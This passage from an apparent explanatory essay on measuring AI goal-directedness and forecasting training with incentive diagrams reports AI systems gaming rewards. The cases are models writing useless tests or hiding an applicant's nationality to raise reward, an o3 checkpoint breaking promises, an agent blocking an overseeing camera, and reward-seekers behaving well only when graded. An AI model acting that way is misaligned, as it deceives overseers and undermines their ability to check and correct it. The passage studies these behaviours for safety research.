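MEG cannot distinguish the two goals when the coin is always on the right, because both predict the same choices, but it can once the coin is placed elsewhere. MEG makes the comparison precise, but the analyst still has to think of the right goals and create situations in which they predict different choices.

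It also depends only on what the system does. Kenton and colleagues considered this a weakness in an earlier measure, which was based on how well an objective compresses behaviour and could count even the rock that happens to fit a pipe as an agent. In the table, an agent whose controls were jammed to the right would get the maximum score for pursuing the coin as long as the coin stayed on the right.

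Researchers have also asked how hard language models try to achieve a goal they are given. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) measured how fully models used their abilities in tasks that required gathering information, thinking and carrying out a plan. They first tested the component skills separately to estimate how well each model could do on the whole task. If a model scored 17 on a task where random actions would score 10 and full use of its skills would score 20, it would have achieved 70% of the possible improvement over random. Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not fully use their abilities, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference.

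A low score on this test could mean that the model gives up easily or that it is pursuing something else, among other explanations. A high score shows that the model pursues the goal in its instructions, but a reward-seeker would do that too if it expected a grader to check. An agent's goal may also shift gradually when it works for a long time without oversight, with only subtle changes in its behaviour, as Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*.

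### Forecasting training and predicting a model

One defence of incentive analysis treats it as a forecast of what enough training will favour. The agent that learned to find cheese fits this reading because it ended up pursuing what its reward had favoured from the start. So do the language models in the experiments on multi-step reward hacking, which learned to write useless tests or hide an applicant's nationality when this raised their reward. The o3 checkpoints also fit, provided the utility node represents the score the grader gives. An analyst who used that node to represent the behaviour OpenAI wanted would have wrongly expected the late checkpoint to keep its promises.

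The analysis is a much weaker guide to a particular model's goals. The early and late o3 checkpoints came from the same run, so an analyst would probably have drawn the same diagram for both, but they responded very differently to the same documents. Even a model that seems to seek reward may have a slightly different goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks.

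A trained system may also have no single goal. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suggests describing a language model as a collection of computations that particular contexts activate. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on some kinds of tasks and not others. For example, a model might try to satisfy users in ordinary conversation but think about graders when it writes code. A diagram for one setting would then have the wrong utility node for the other.

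The forecast is most useful for situations that resemble training and for goals that reduce the system's reward when they are wrong, but it is less reliable as a safety guarantee. Removing a path from the training diagram removes one reason for training to produce the behaviour designers fear. The system may still have learned that behaviour earlier, or acquired it alongside other traits that training rewarded. In the Camera Dropbox experiment, further training stopped an agent from blocking the camera, but the agent could get more of the new reward by changing its behaviour. Training would not create the same pressure to change a habit that doesn't lower reward.
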